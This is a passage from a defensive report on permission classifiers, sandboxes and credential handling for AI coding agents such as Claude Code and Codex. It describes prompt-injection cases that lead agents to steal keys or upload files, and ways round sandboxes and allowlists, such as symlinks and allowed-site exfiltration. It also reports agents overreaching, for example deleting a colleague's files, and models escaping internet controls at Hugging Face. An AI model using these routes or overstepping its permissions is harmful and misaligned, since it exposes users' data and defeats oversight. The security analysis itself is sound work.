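In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. In such cases, the classifier treated the request as permission without checking whether it covered such a destructive action. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

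The company later tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier using some of the attacks that had succeeded. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

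### Requests that leave the limits unsaid

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates on deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tidying-up tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared cluster. Each task had a fixed set of things the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that affected anything outside that set.

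Part of the problem was that the classifier never saw many of these actions. When the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent often edited the list of files directly, and auto mode lets edits in the project folder through at the first step. Anthropic allows this because developers can undo such edits with version control, but reverting a file doesn't undo what the edit has already done to a live system. Among the actions that did reach the classifier, it still missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. The researchers say their results are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put forbidden targets right beside permitted ones.

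In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested newer versions of three products on the same tasks in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-bounds actions, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions, and there was no good statistical evidence that they could tell the two kinds apart.

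The checkers had the user's request and the tool results to go on, but of 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose, and the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

Adding a sentence that stated the limits made the checkers much more accurate. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of the out-of-bounds actions, Qwen Code's missed 20% and Codex's missed between 20% and 26%. All three also blocked fewer permitted actions. Using a stronger model as the checker did not help Codex or Qwen Code. When the agents themselves repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-bounds action in 384 runs.

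Real users won't write limits this complete, since the researchers took theirs from the answer key. It is also debatable whether a checker errs when it allows something nobody told it was forbidden. But the colleague's files would have been gone either way, and only the user knew the rule.

This is a good reason to involve people, but a yes-or-no prompt about a command is a poor way to do it. Users know the answer to a question such as "Only your own files, or everyone's?" and can give it in a second. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted their agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode, by contrast, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

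On the day auto mode was released, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he did not trust protections against prompt injection that rely on AI, because the same input can produce different answers. Yang and colleagues found this inconsistency in Claude Code's checker. When they gave it the same 24 out-of-bounds actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

Willison also noted that auto mode lets the agent install any package the project already lists. If an attacker has poisoned one of those packages, the classifier treats the installation as ordinary. He prefers a sandbox, which applies the same limits every time.

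### Manual and automatic approval in real use

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in customers' sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, and had a model grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

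These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions were flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, and six in each group caused serious harm, the shares would be the reported 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Nothing suggests this happened, but the published percentages are not enough to rule it out.

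Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional at the time. People who kept approving by hand may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes are more serious, or because they had never changed their settings. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode did not cause a large increase in accidents, but it is weak evidence that switching to auto mode makes a given user's work safer.

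### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent reviews far fewer actions, because Codex normally works inside a sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer, itself a Codex agent, judges only actions that need approval, mostly requests to exceed the sandbox's limits. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

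Codex's reviewer sees more than Claude's classifier does. It reads the tools' output and the agent's visible messages, and it can run read-only checks, so it could find out who owns "job abc123". But hostile text in the tools' output can also reach it. In Yang and colleagues' test, Codex's reviewer still missed more than the other checkers did, though each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so the test doesn't compare them fairly.

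Auto-review weighs the danger of an action against the user's permission. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it always refuses critical risks and allows high risks only if the user has given enough authorisation. Low and medium risks can go ahead if the policy allows them. This may explain some of its misses. After Yang and colleagues stated the limits, the reviewer labelled 76 of 84 out-of-bounds actions as having little authorisation, but it still approved 16 of them after rating them medium risk. Nearly all of its explanations for those 16 approvals mentioned that the damage would be small or reversible.

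In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overreaching actions and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to steal data or run an attacker's code. The 9.7% falls inside the interval for Claude's 17%, and Anthropic tested real cases rather than synthetic ones, so the two results don't show which checker is better. Trajectory Labs later measured a much higher figure for prompt injection, 5.83%, but it tested a newer model in Codex with different attacks.

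Trębacz and colleagues write that human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it offers no guarantee. An agent deliberately hiding its aims could make a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. OpenAI (2026) describes using Auto-review for its own staff together with a mandatory sandbox, a list of permitted websites and detailed logs.

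### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

The value of either kind of approval depends on how many of an agent's actions are dangerous. Nobody has a reliable figure, so suppose it is 10 in every 10,000. A person who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions would stop about 1.4 of the 10, and a classifier that catches 89% would stop about 8.9. If the classifier also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, it would stop about 40 of them.

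| | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not measured |
| Classifier | 8.9 | 1.1 | About 40 |

The 13.6% and 89% rates come from the August study of paid testers, while the 0.4% rate comes from Anthropic's internal traffic in March, before several changes to the classifier. With the March miss rate of 17%, the classifier would stop 8.3 out of 10 dangerous actions, or 7 to 9 across the interval.

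The classifier does better in all these versions, but fewer than one in five of the roughly 49 actions it blocks are dangerous. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about one in 46 blocked actions would be. Anyone who reviewed the blocked actions would soon conclude that the classifier was overcautious, and might start approving whatever it had stopped.

False alarms do less harm here than in most security systems, because the agent usually finds another route without interrupting anyone. With manual approval, the user has to answer all 10,000 prompts. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or just under eight seconds each. At that pace, 10,000 prompts would take about 22 hours.

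The example counts dangerous actions but ignores how much harm each would do. It also assumes ordinary work. Claude Code's checker blocked 37% of permitted actions on Yang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, a rate that would produce about 3,700 false alarms in 10,000 actions. A team whose daily requests resemble those tasks can expect worse results than the table shows.

### When human review is worth its cost

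Approving every command by hand is seldom worth the cost once a classifier is running. At an assumed $90 an hour, 22 hours of answering prompts costs about $2,000. Without a classifier, those approvals stop 1.4 dangerous actions, at roughly $1,500 each. In Anthropic's study, people caught six commands in 1,053 that the classifier had missed. In this example, that comes to 0.06 of a dangerous action, which raises the cost to about $35,000 per dangerous action stopped.

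That could still be a bargain for a company whose agents can reach its customer database, but the company can get more for its money by reviewing only the actions that change live systems. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 actions do so, one in a hundred of these is dangerous, and an engineer spends ten minutes reviewing each of the 20. If the engineer catches 60% of the dangerous ones, close to the rate in Yan's experiment, the cost is about $2,500 per dangerous action stopped. All these inputs are guesses except the 60%, which comes from people doing a different task. The advantage is large because the engineer reviews only the actions more likely to be dangerous, and has few enough to read each one properly.

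Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and concedes that someone who really does check every action by hand might be worse off switching to it. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments. By November, interactive terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default. Sessions still start with manual prompts at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American medical privacy law.

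Users can often step in most effectively when they review the agent's plan, because they make one decision instead of hundreds and can say which files or database the agent may touch. They already correct plans far more often than they refuse commands. After reviewing the plan, they can let the classifier handle routine commands and manually approve a few that can't be undone. Claude Code supports this with "ask" rules, which force a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode.

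An "ask" rule matches the command as written, so a rule for the usual deployment command may not catch a script that does the same job. For the most serious actions, the system that carries them out should therefore require approval itself. Whatever command the agent runs, a server can block the deployment of new code until a second engineer has approved it from an account the agent can't use.

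## How does a sandbox limit what an agent can reach?

A sandbox runs an agent's commands on the user's computer with fewer permissions than the user has. The operating system enforces this limit, so a forbidden action fails whether the model misread the task, overreached or followed an attacker's instructions. A server that refuses to deploy code without a second engineer's approval limits the agent in a similar way.

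### Limits that pass from program to program

To open a file or contact another computer, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can deny it. Programs normally inherit the user identity of the program that started them, and they inherit sandbox restrictions in the same way. If a sandboxed shell starts Python and Python starts git, all three are under the same limits.

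A harness can't limit what an agent can reach just by checking commands. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a harness can inspect a command before it runs, but can't see or control the programs the command then starts. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to run a forbidden one. For example, a harness that always allows `make`, a common tool for building software, also allows whatever commands a project's makefile contains. In a sandbox, those commands still run, but they can't change files outside the project.

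On Macs, both Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into macOS. On Linux, they use bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the computer's files and network. They can also use seccomp, which blocks chosen types of request to the kernel. Windows had nothing ready-made that suited Codex, so OpenAI built its own sandbox.

### OpenAI's sandbox for Windows

OpenAI's engineers considered three tools that come with Windows, and Wiesen explains why they rejected each one:

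- AppContainer confines apps that know in advance exactly what they need. Codex doesn't, because it may run git, Python, a package manager or any other program a task calls for.
- Windows Sandbox, the disposable virtual desktop, would have kept Codex away from the user's actual files and tools. It is also missing from the Home edition of Windows.
- Mandatory Integrity Control gives programs and files a trust level, and a program can't write to a file with a higher level than its own. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and marked the project folder as low too. But every other low-trust program on the computer could then have written to the project.

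The engineers began their own design with file writes. Windows identifies each user and group by a security identifier, or SID, and a protected folder has a list of the SIDs that may use it. A SID doesn't have to belong to a real user. The engineers created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write in the project folder. They then ran the agent's commands with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check two things before each write:

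1. Does the user whose identity the command carries have permission to write here?
2. Does at least one SID on the token's restricted list, which includes `sandbox-write`, have permission too?

Suppose a command tries to overwrite a letter in the developer's Documents folder. She has permission to write there, but `sandbox-write` doesn't, so Windows blocks the write. Both have permission in the project folder, so a write there succeeds. Codex still blocks writes to a few folders inside the project, such as `.git` and `.codex`, because they contain settings that affect what git or the agent does later. Reading a file requires only the user's permission, so the agent's commands can still read nearly everything she can.

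Network access was harder to limit. The engineers wanted the first version to work without administrator rights, which ruled out the Windows firewall, so they used environment variables. Many programs send their traffic through the address given in a variable called `HTTPS_PROXY`. OpenAI set it to an address with no server, which made ordinary downloads fail. The engineers also disabled git's usual ways of connecting and put dummy versions of two remote-login tools where programs would find them before the real ones.

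These limits were only advisory, because a program that ignored the variable or opened its own connection could still use the internet. Malware would do that deliberately, but Wiesen notes that many harmless programs would do it too.

A firewall rule would apply to every program, but it could single out the agent's commands only if they ran under separate user accounts. OpenAI therefore stopped trying to avoid administrator rights. The final design requests them once, during set-up, and creates two local accounts. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from `CodexSandboxOffline` but does not restrict `CodexSandboxOnline`. Codex runs each command as one of these users, and the double check on writes still applies.

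Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's profile folder, so after the change of account, the agent's commands couldn't read the developer's files, including some they needed. OpenAI fixed this by giving the sandbox accounts read access to her profile and to common system folders. Without that access, the separate accounts would have protected the keys in her profile from the agent, but OpenAI wanted Codex to be able to read what the user can read.

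Wiesen's account dates from 13 May 2026, as Vaughan notes in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026), and the design has kept changing. OpenAI still offers the version that doesn't need administrator rights as a weaker fallback for computers where company policy blocks the full set-up. By September, developers were adding support for MXC, another Windows mechanism, according to a log of code changes published by Navigara.

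### What happens to a cloud key

Suppose the developer who maintains an online shop keeps a key to the company's cloud account in a file in her home folder. Her agent's sandbox lets it read almost any file but write only in the project, and blocks all network access. The agent then reads a web page saved in the project, where an attacker has hidden instructions to steal the key.

The agent can read the file and print the key. It can't send the key to the attacker or use it with the cloud provider, because both require network access that the sandbox blocks.

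But the key leaves the laptop, because the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends the command's output to the model's provider. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that Claude Code transmits the files it reads whether or not it runs in a sandbox. A careful company would replace the key even though the provider is not the attacker. The agent could also copy the key into a project file, and the developer might later publish that file without noticing the key.

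If she allows network access so that the agent can install packages, a single command can send the key to the attacker. The agent can then also log in to the cloud account, so it could delete the shop's storage by mistake.

Anthropic tried a similar theft in an internal security exercise in February 2026, according to its *How we contain Claude across products*. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt that included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had pasted in the instructions, they appeared to be what the user wanted, and a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes would have had no grounds to flag the theft. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it.

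An egress allowlist is a middle option between no network access and unrestricted access, because it lets the agent connect only to approved destinations. A developer could permit only the package registry and GitHub, for example. In Codex, according to OpenAI, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate feature that applies the list.

Claude Code enforces its list through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on connections to permitted sites. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a private network with no connection to the real one. On Macs, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Anthropic also sets variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, as OpenAI's first Windows version did, but in Claude Code's sandbox a program that ignores them can't connect.

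With the allowlist in place, the agent can't reach the attacker's own server. It also can't reach the cloud account, unless the developer adds the cloud provider to the list so the agent can deploy the shop.

### When an allowed site carries the data out

GitHub is still on the list, and anyone can have a GitHub account. The agent could put the key in a public project there, much as the Nx malware did with its victims' secrets.

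Claude Cowork had the same problem with a site that seemed even safer. Its allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to reach the model. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the connection was to Anthropic.

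Allowing a site allows everything a program can do there, so Anthropic's engineers now describe each allowlist entry as granting a capability. They had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. They fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works. This fix relies on Anthropic knowing which token to expect. A company that allows GitHub would need a similar way to tell its own projects from a stranger's.

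A connection can also reach a site that the allowlist was meant to block. Claude Code's proxy normally checks the hostname a program supplies without decrypting the traffic, so hostile code might name an allowed site and connect to another. Codex checks which address a hostname leads to before allowing the connection, but OpenAI warns that the address can change afterwards. It advises anyone who expects such attacks to filter traffic at a lower level too.

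The more direct way to protect this key is to stop the agent's commands from reading the file. Claude Code has a setting for this, and OpenAI lets users make chosen files unreadable while leaving the project writable. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so its users have to list the files themselves. NVIDIA's security team treats blocking network access and writes outside the project as mandatory, but only recommends blocking reads there, partly because development tools often need some of those files.

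In Claude Code, how much the rule blocks also depends on where the user sets it. A rule in the sandbox's own settings stops `cat` from printing the key, but not Claude's built-in tool for reading files, which runs outside the sandbox. A rule in the permission settings stops both, because the sandbox applies those rules too. But if the agent needs the key to deploy the shop, making it unreadable prevents deployment as well as theft. The key then has to stay outside the sandbox, and the agent needs another way to log in.

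### Programs the sandbox doesn't cover

Other parts of Claude Code run outside its sandbox too, including local connectors and hooks (commands that run at set points in a session). These have the user's full permissions. Anthropic also offers a tool, still in beta, that puts all of Claude Code inside one boundary.

Some products don't put their local agents in a sandbox. In *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, GitLab explains that its agents' file tools can open only files in the project, but the agents' shell commands can use the network and open any file the user can, including those the file tools must ignore. GitLab recommends running the agents in a container.

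An agent can also get around the sandbox through the files it writes. It needs to be able to write in the project, and the developer or her editor may later run those files with full permissions. A hijacked agent could put a harmful command in a test, and the command would run without the sandbox's limits when she ran the tests in her own terminal.

Vendors protect the files most likely to let an agent's changes take effect outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the agent's own settings, to editor settings and to the startup files that a shell runs automatically. A sandbox can't block writes to the project's own code in the same way, because the agent's job is to change that code. If the agent writes a harmful test, only a review of the changes can catch it.

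Code can also run before the user has a chance to stop it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and a hook in its settings ran while Claude Code was starting up. Claude Code now waits for the user to answer the trust prompt before it reads these settings.

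### Process sandboxes, containers, virtual machines and remote computers

Seatbelt and bubblewrap are process sandboxes, which restrict programs on the user's ordinary system. A container adds a separate set of files and tools but still uses the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a remote environment runs on someone else's hardware.

The start-up times below are rough figures for Linux from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper that presents a competing process sandbox. The set-up ratings are Anthropic's, for running Claude Code.

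| Method | What separates the agent from the laptop | Start-up time | Works with the user's own files and tools? | Set-up effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Restrictions applied by the laptop's kernel | About 30 ms with bubblewrap | Yes, though some tools fail | Minimal to low |
| Container | Separate files and tools, same kernel | About 300 ms with Docker | Only with folders the user shares and tools she installs in it | Medium to high |
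| Virtual machine | A separate kernel | About 100 ms with Firecracker, a very small one | Only with folders she shares and tools she installs in it | High |
| Remote environment | A separate computer | Not given | Only with files she uploads or connects | None if the provider runs it |

The separate kernel matters because process sandboxes and containers both depend on the laptop's own kernel. A flaw in that kernel could let hostile code escape from either one and take over the computer. In a virtual machine, the same code would first attack the virtual machine's kernel and would then have to break out of the virtual machine. Sandboxes of several kinds have had flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that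 hosts AI models.

Running an agent in a virtual machine can hide its activity from a company's security team. When Anthropic put Cowork in one, companies found that their endpoint security software could detect the virtual machine but not what the agent was doing inside it. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

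Virtual machines can also be awkward to maintain. At first all of Cowork ran inside one, so if the machine failed to start, Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside, so that only the code Claude runs stayed in the virtual machine. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some need to reach programs on the user's computer.

A virtual machine doesn't protect whatever the user shares with it. If she gives Cowork write access to a folder, a hijacked agent can damage the files there. Cowork therefore lets her make a shared folder read-only, or allow the agent to change files but not delete them. An agent that can't delete a file could still replace its contents with nonsense.

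A remote environment keeps an agent off the user's computer altogether. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex installs what a project needs while it has network access, then removes the secrets used for set-up and goes offline before the agent starts work. This suits a self-contained coding task, but not one that involves files scattered around the user's computer. The user also has to trust the provider to maintain the isolation.

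### Sandlock

Start-up time matters more for agents than for most programs because agents run many short commands. In BeyondTrust's data, a prompt led to nearly ten commands. Starting a new container for each command would add about three seconds per prompt at the rate in the table. A developer could avoid most of the delay by keeping one container running, but files and secrets from earlier tasks would build up inside it.

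Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to give each command a fresh sandbox at little cost. It runs on Linux without administrator rights and divides the work according to when the answer is available:

- Sandlock turns rules that never change, such as which folders a command may read, into kernel rules before the command starts. It uses seccomp and Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up some of its own access to files.
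- Other decisions depend on what the command does, such as which address it contacts. The kernel pauses these requests and passes them to a supervisor, a separate program that can allow or refuse them.

When a command asks to connect to an address, the supervisor makes its own copy of the address, checks the copy and uses it to open the connection. A hostile program therefore can't get approval for a safe address and then switch to another one just before connecting.

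In the Sandlock paper's tests on an ordinary computer, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's start time. Docker took 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. The database Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Under Docker, it reached about 76% of its normal speed.

Rules about particular sites add more delay, because the supervisor handles each message. A short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The extra 35 microseconds is a large increase in percentage terms, but it is negligible for an agent that waits a second or more for its model.

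Sandlock can also set a command's file changes aside until the user accepts or discards them. If an agent deleted the wrong folder, the user could discard the deletion. This works only for files on the computer, so a request that deletes a cloud database still takes effect immediately.

Sandlock also lets developers divide a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data without network access, while another uses the network but receives only what the first passes on. This separates the parts of the lethal trifecta. However, Sandlock doesn't check the data that passes between stages, and it offers little protection if the developer divides the task badly.

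Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on whether Sandlock enforced its rules, and all ten came out as expected. The checks show that the basic rules work, but not that Sandlock would stop a determined attacker. Python, Node.js and two other common tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders, but Wang and Zheng haven't tested compatibility widely. Sandlock also relies on the laptop's kernel, and they still recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile programs from several customers on one computer.

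### Permissions for files instead of names

Sandlock's supervisor copies an address so that it can't change between the check and the connection. Files have a similar weakness because one file can have several names. A symbolic link is a file that points to another, so if `config.txt` links to `.env`, opening `config.txt` gives access to the passwords in `.env`. A rule that forbids reading `.env` won't prevent this if it is checked only against the name in the request.

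This has caused real vulnerabilities, including one in six coding assistants that Commey (2026) describes in *Names Are Not Objects*. A project contained a link to a file in the user's home folder, and the assistants' approval prompts showed only the link's name, so users approved changes to that file while thinking they were approving changes to the project.

Commey's prototype for macOS applies permissions to the file itself. The agent runs in a sandbox that can't open project files, start programs or use the network directly. It has to send requests to a separate program called a broker. When the agent asks to read a file, the broker:

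1. follows any links to find the file that the name leads to
2. applies the rules to that file, and asks a person if they require approval
3. opens the file one folder at a time, refusing any link that has appeared since the check
4. compares the file's identification number with the one it checked, and stops if they differ.

The prompt shows the real file, so if `config.txt` points to `.env`, a request for `config.txt` appears as a request to read `.env`. The user's approval works once and only for that file. The broker also applies the same rules to any program it starts, so the agent can't get round them by writing a Python script.

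Commey tested 74 attacks, including recreations of ten that researchers had disclosed in 2025 and 2026. Of the 74, 56 succeeded against a list of permitted tools and an ordinary command sandbox. Only two succeeded against the new design, and the broker held 14 for a person to review. Both successful attacks disguised a secret in messages to an allowed site, another example of an attack that an allowlist doesn't stop.

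The comparison makes the ordinary sandbox look somewhat worse than it is, because eleven of the attacks targeted signed requests and approvals, protections it didn't have. Excluding those eleven, 45 of 63 attacks (71%) succeeded against the ordinary sandbox, and two still succeeded against the new design. Commey also wrote both the attacks and the defence, and tested them on one small Python project with scripted requests instead of a real agent. The 71% isn't the failure rate of Codex or Claude Code, since the test only approximated their sandboxes, but some of the weaknesses apply to them directly. For example, a command that can read every file will find the passwords whatever name they are stored under.

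Such a system was hard to build correctly, even for someone looking for this problem. Commey found eight flaws in the prototype, and seven of them came from confusing a name with the thing it referred to. In one, the agent got approval to read a harmless certificate through a link, pointed the link at `.env`, and then used the approval to read the passwords in that file.

The design also blocks some ordinary work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer tasks. The failures were running a build that starts other programs, creating a separate Python installation for a project, and using a common git shortcut for saving changes. An ordinary sandbox completed everything. Each request took about 4 milliseconds and programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer, which most users wouldn't notice.

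### Why people switch sandboxes off

A sandbox can make an agent less annoying. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed approval. Even so, it is off by default, and developers who turn it on soon find commands that no longer work. Anthropic's list of known problems includes some everyday tools:

- Docker doesn't work in the sandbox.
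- Jest, a popular tool for testing JavaScript, hangs or fails unless the developer disables one of its helper programs.
- On Macs, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may be unable to verify secure connections.
- Most database clients can't connect even to an allowed server, because they don't use the proxy.

The stronger network limit causes the last problem. The first version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox would have let through the database client and any malware that opened its own connection.

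The quickest fix for a tool that doesn't work in the sandbox is to run it outside. The tool then has the user's full permissions, which often gives the agent more freedom than the user intended. For example, Docker Compose starts programs according to a file in the project. If the user exempts Docker Compose from the sandbox, the agent can edit that file and then run Docker Compose with the user's permissions. If a tool only needs one more folder or website, it is safer to add that to the list of what the sandbox allows.

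Claude Code can also leave the sandbox without a change to its settings. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside. The user normally has to approve this, or the classifier does in auto mode, but in bypass mode the second attempt runs without a check. Bypass mode also lets commands contact sites that aren't on the allowlist, unless the user has made the list strict. Someone who turns on the sandbox and then bypass mode may therefore believe that the sandbox has replaced the prompts, even though Claude can leave it after a command fails. Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only inside a boundary that contains all of Claude Code, such as a container or virtual machine. It also offers a strict mode that disables the second attempt, and a company can impose this mode on its staff.

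A sandbox may not be running even if nobody has switched it off. By default, Claude Code runs commands outside its sandbox if a program the sandbox needs is missing, and the sandbox doesn't support Windows directly. Codex's sandbox may not start inside a Docker container. In that case OpenAI suggests giving Codex full access within the container, but warns that a malicious project could then steal anything there, including Codex's own login.

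Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, so it's hard to know how far to trust them, though he praises Anthropic's documentation of its own. The developer can learn more from a short test than from a product's description. She can ask the agent to create a file in her home folder and to contact a site that isn't on the list, refusing any request to try again outside the sandbox. If either attempt succeeds, the limits she thought she had set aren't working.

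## How can an agent work without holding its user's credentials?

If a sandbox hides a cloud key from an agent, the agent can't steal the key, but it can't use the key to deploy the online shop either. A developer can ease this conflict in four ways, listed here from the least effort to the most:

1. Move long-lived keys out of files that any program can read.
2. Replace them with tokens that expire soon and allow only a few actions.
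3. Give the agent an account of its own.
4. Keep the real key in a separate service, which checks the agent's requests and adds the key to those it approves.

### What a keyring protects

Keys and tokens often sit unencrypted in configuration files and logs, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST. The quickest improvement is to move them into the system keyring, an encrypted store that comes with the operating system. OpenAI does this with its staff's copies of Codex, keeping the logins for Codex and its connectors in the keyring.

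A keyring protects keys stored on disk, so someone who steals the laptop or copies a backup gets only encrypted data. It also prevents some accidents. The agent at PocketOS found its token in an unrelated file, which could not have happened if the token had been in a keyring.

But a keyring has to give credentials to the programs that need them, and it normally unlocks when the user logs in. On Windows, and commonly on Linux, any program running as the user can then read the saved credentials. macOS is stricter because it can ask the user before one program reads a credential that another program saved. An agent may still get around this by running a program that already has permission. For example, the GitHub command-line tool's `gh auth token` command prints the saved token.

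Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that desktop operating systems offer no good way to give an agent access to everything on the computer except the password manager, bank accounts and cloud keys.

### Tokens that expire

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A service that receives one can't tell whether it came from the developer, her agent or a thief, so the damage from a stolen token depends on what it allows and how long it lasts.

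OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for issuing limited tokens. When a developer connects an agent to GitHub, GitHub shows her the access the agent is requesting. If she agrees, the agent receives a token instead of her password. The token has a scope (the set of actions it allows) and usually an expiry time.

Making tokens expire quickly mainly limits what a thief can do with them later. Most of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack still worked more than a day later, by which time one-hour tokens would have expired. But an agent can do damage well within an hour. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a narrow scope would have prevented it.

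Short-lived tokens offer little protection unless the developer keeps the credential used to request them out of the agent's reach. If the laptop holds a long-lived credential that can request a new token every hour, an agent that can read this credential can request new tokens too.

Two additions to OAuth make tokens safer:

- **Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP)** ties a token to a private key. The program signs each request with the key, and the service rejects requests without a valid signature. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it, but a hijacked agent that can read both the token and the key can send both to an attacker.
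- **Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)** let a program ask for something more specific than an ordinary scope, such as permission to comment on one issue instead of permission to write to every project. This works only with services whose developers have added support for it.

### An account for the agent

If a service issues a token in the developer's name, its logs will show the agent's actions as hers, even if the token is narrow. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, told NIST that its members had reported private equity firms giving AI assistants people's own logins, with access to email and company documents.

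An agent with its own account leaves its own records. It also doesn't automatically get the developer's access, so someone has to decide what to give it. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* recommends running such an agent on a separate machine or a cloud virtual machine, or at least under a separate operating-system account. How much a separate account restricts the agent depends on the account's permissions. For example, the separate accounts in OpenAI's Windows sandbox can still read the developer's keys.

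*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) illustrates the same weakness with a hypothetical purchasing agent. A team with a tight deadline lets the agent use an existing service account, one that belongs to a program instead of a person. The account has broad purchasing permissions and long-lived credentials, and nobody is named as responsible for the agent. Within two weeks the agent has placed orders that break company policy and changed suppliers' bank details. Although it never used an employee's password, the agent could do as much damage through the service account as it could have through an employee's account.

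An agent account shared by many people can also expose data to users who aren't allowed to see it. For example, a company's agent might be able to read salary files because the personnel department needs it to. If a salesperson asked for a colleague's salary and the agent answered, it would be a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. To prevent this, the company can give each department a separate agent account, or the system holding the files can check who the agent is working for.

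### A request through a credential-adding proxy

The most thorough of the four changes lets the agent use a key without holding it. In Claude Cowork's remote sessions, Clinton explains, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credentials to connector requests. Thoughtworks describes a similar feature in Gondolin, a tool that runs small virtual machines on the user's computer. Programs inside the virtual machine get only placeholders, which Gondolin replaces with the real keys as requests leave.

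Suppose the developer of the online shop sets up such a proxy for her cloud key. She gives the agent a placeholder, `CLOUD_KEY_1`, and asks it to deploy version 42 of the shop:

1. The agent's command prepares the deployment request, with `CLOUD_KEY_1` where the key should go.
2. The request goes to the proxy, because the sandbox has no other network connection.
3. The proxy checks the destination and the requested action. Its rules allow deployments of this shop and nothing else in the cloud account, so it would refuse a request to delete the database.
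4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on.
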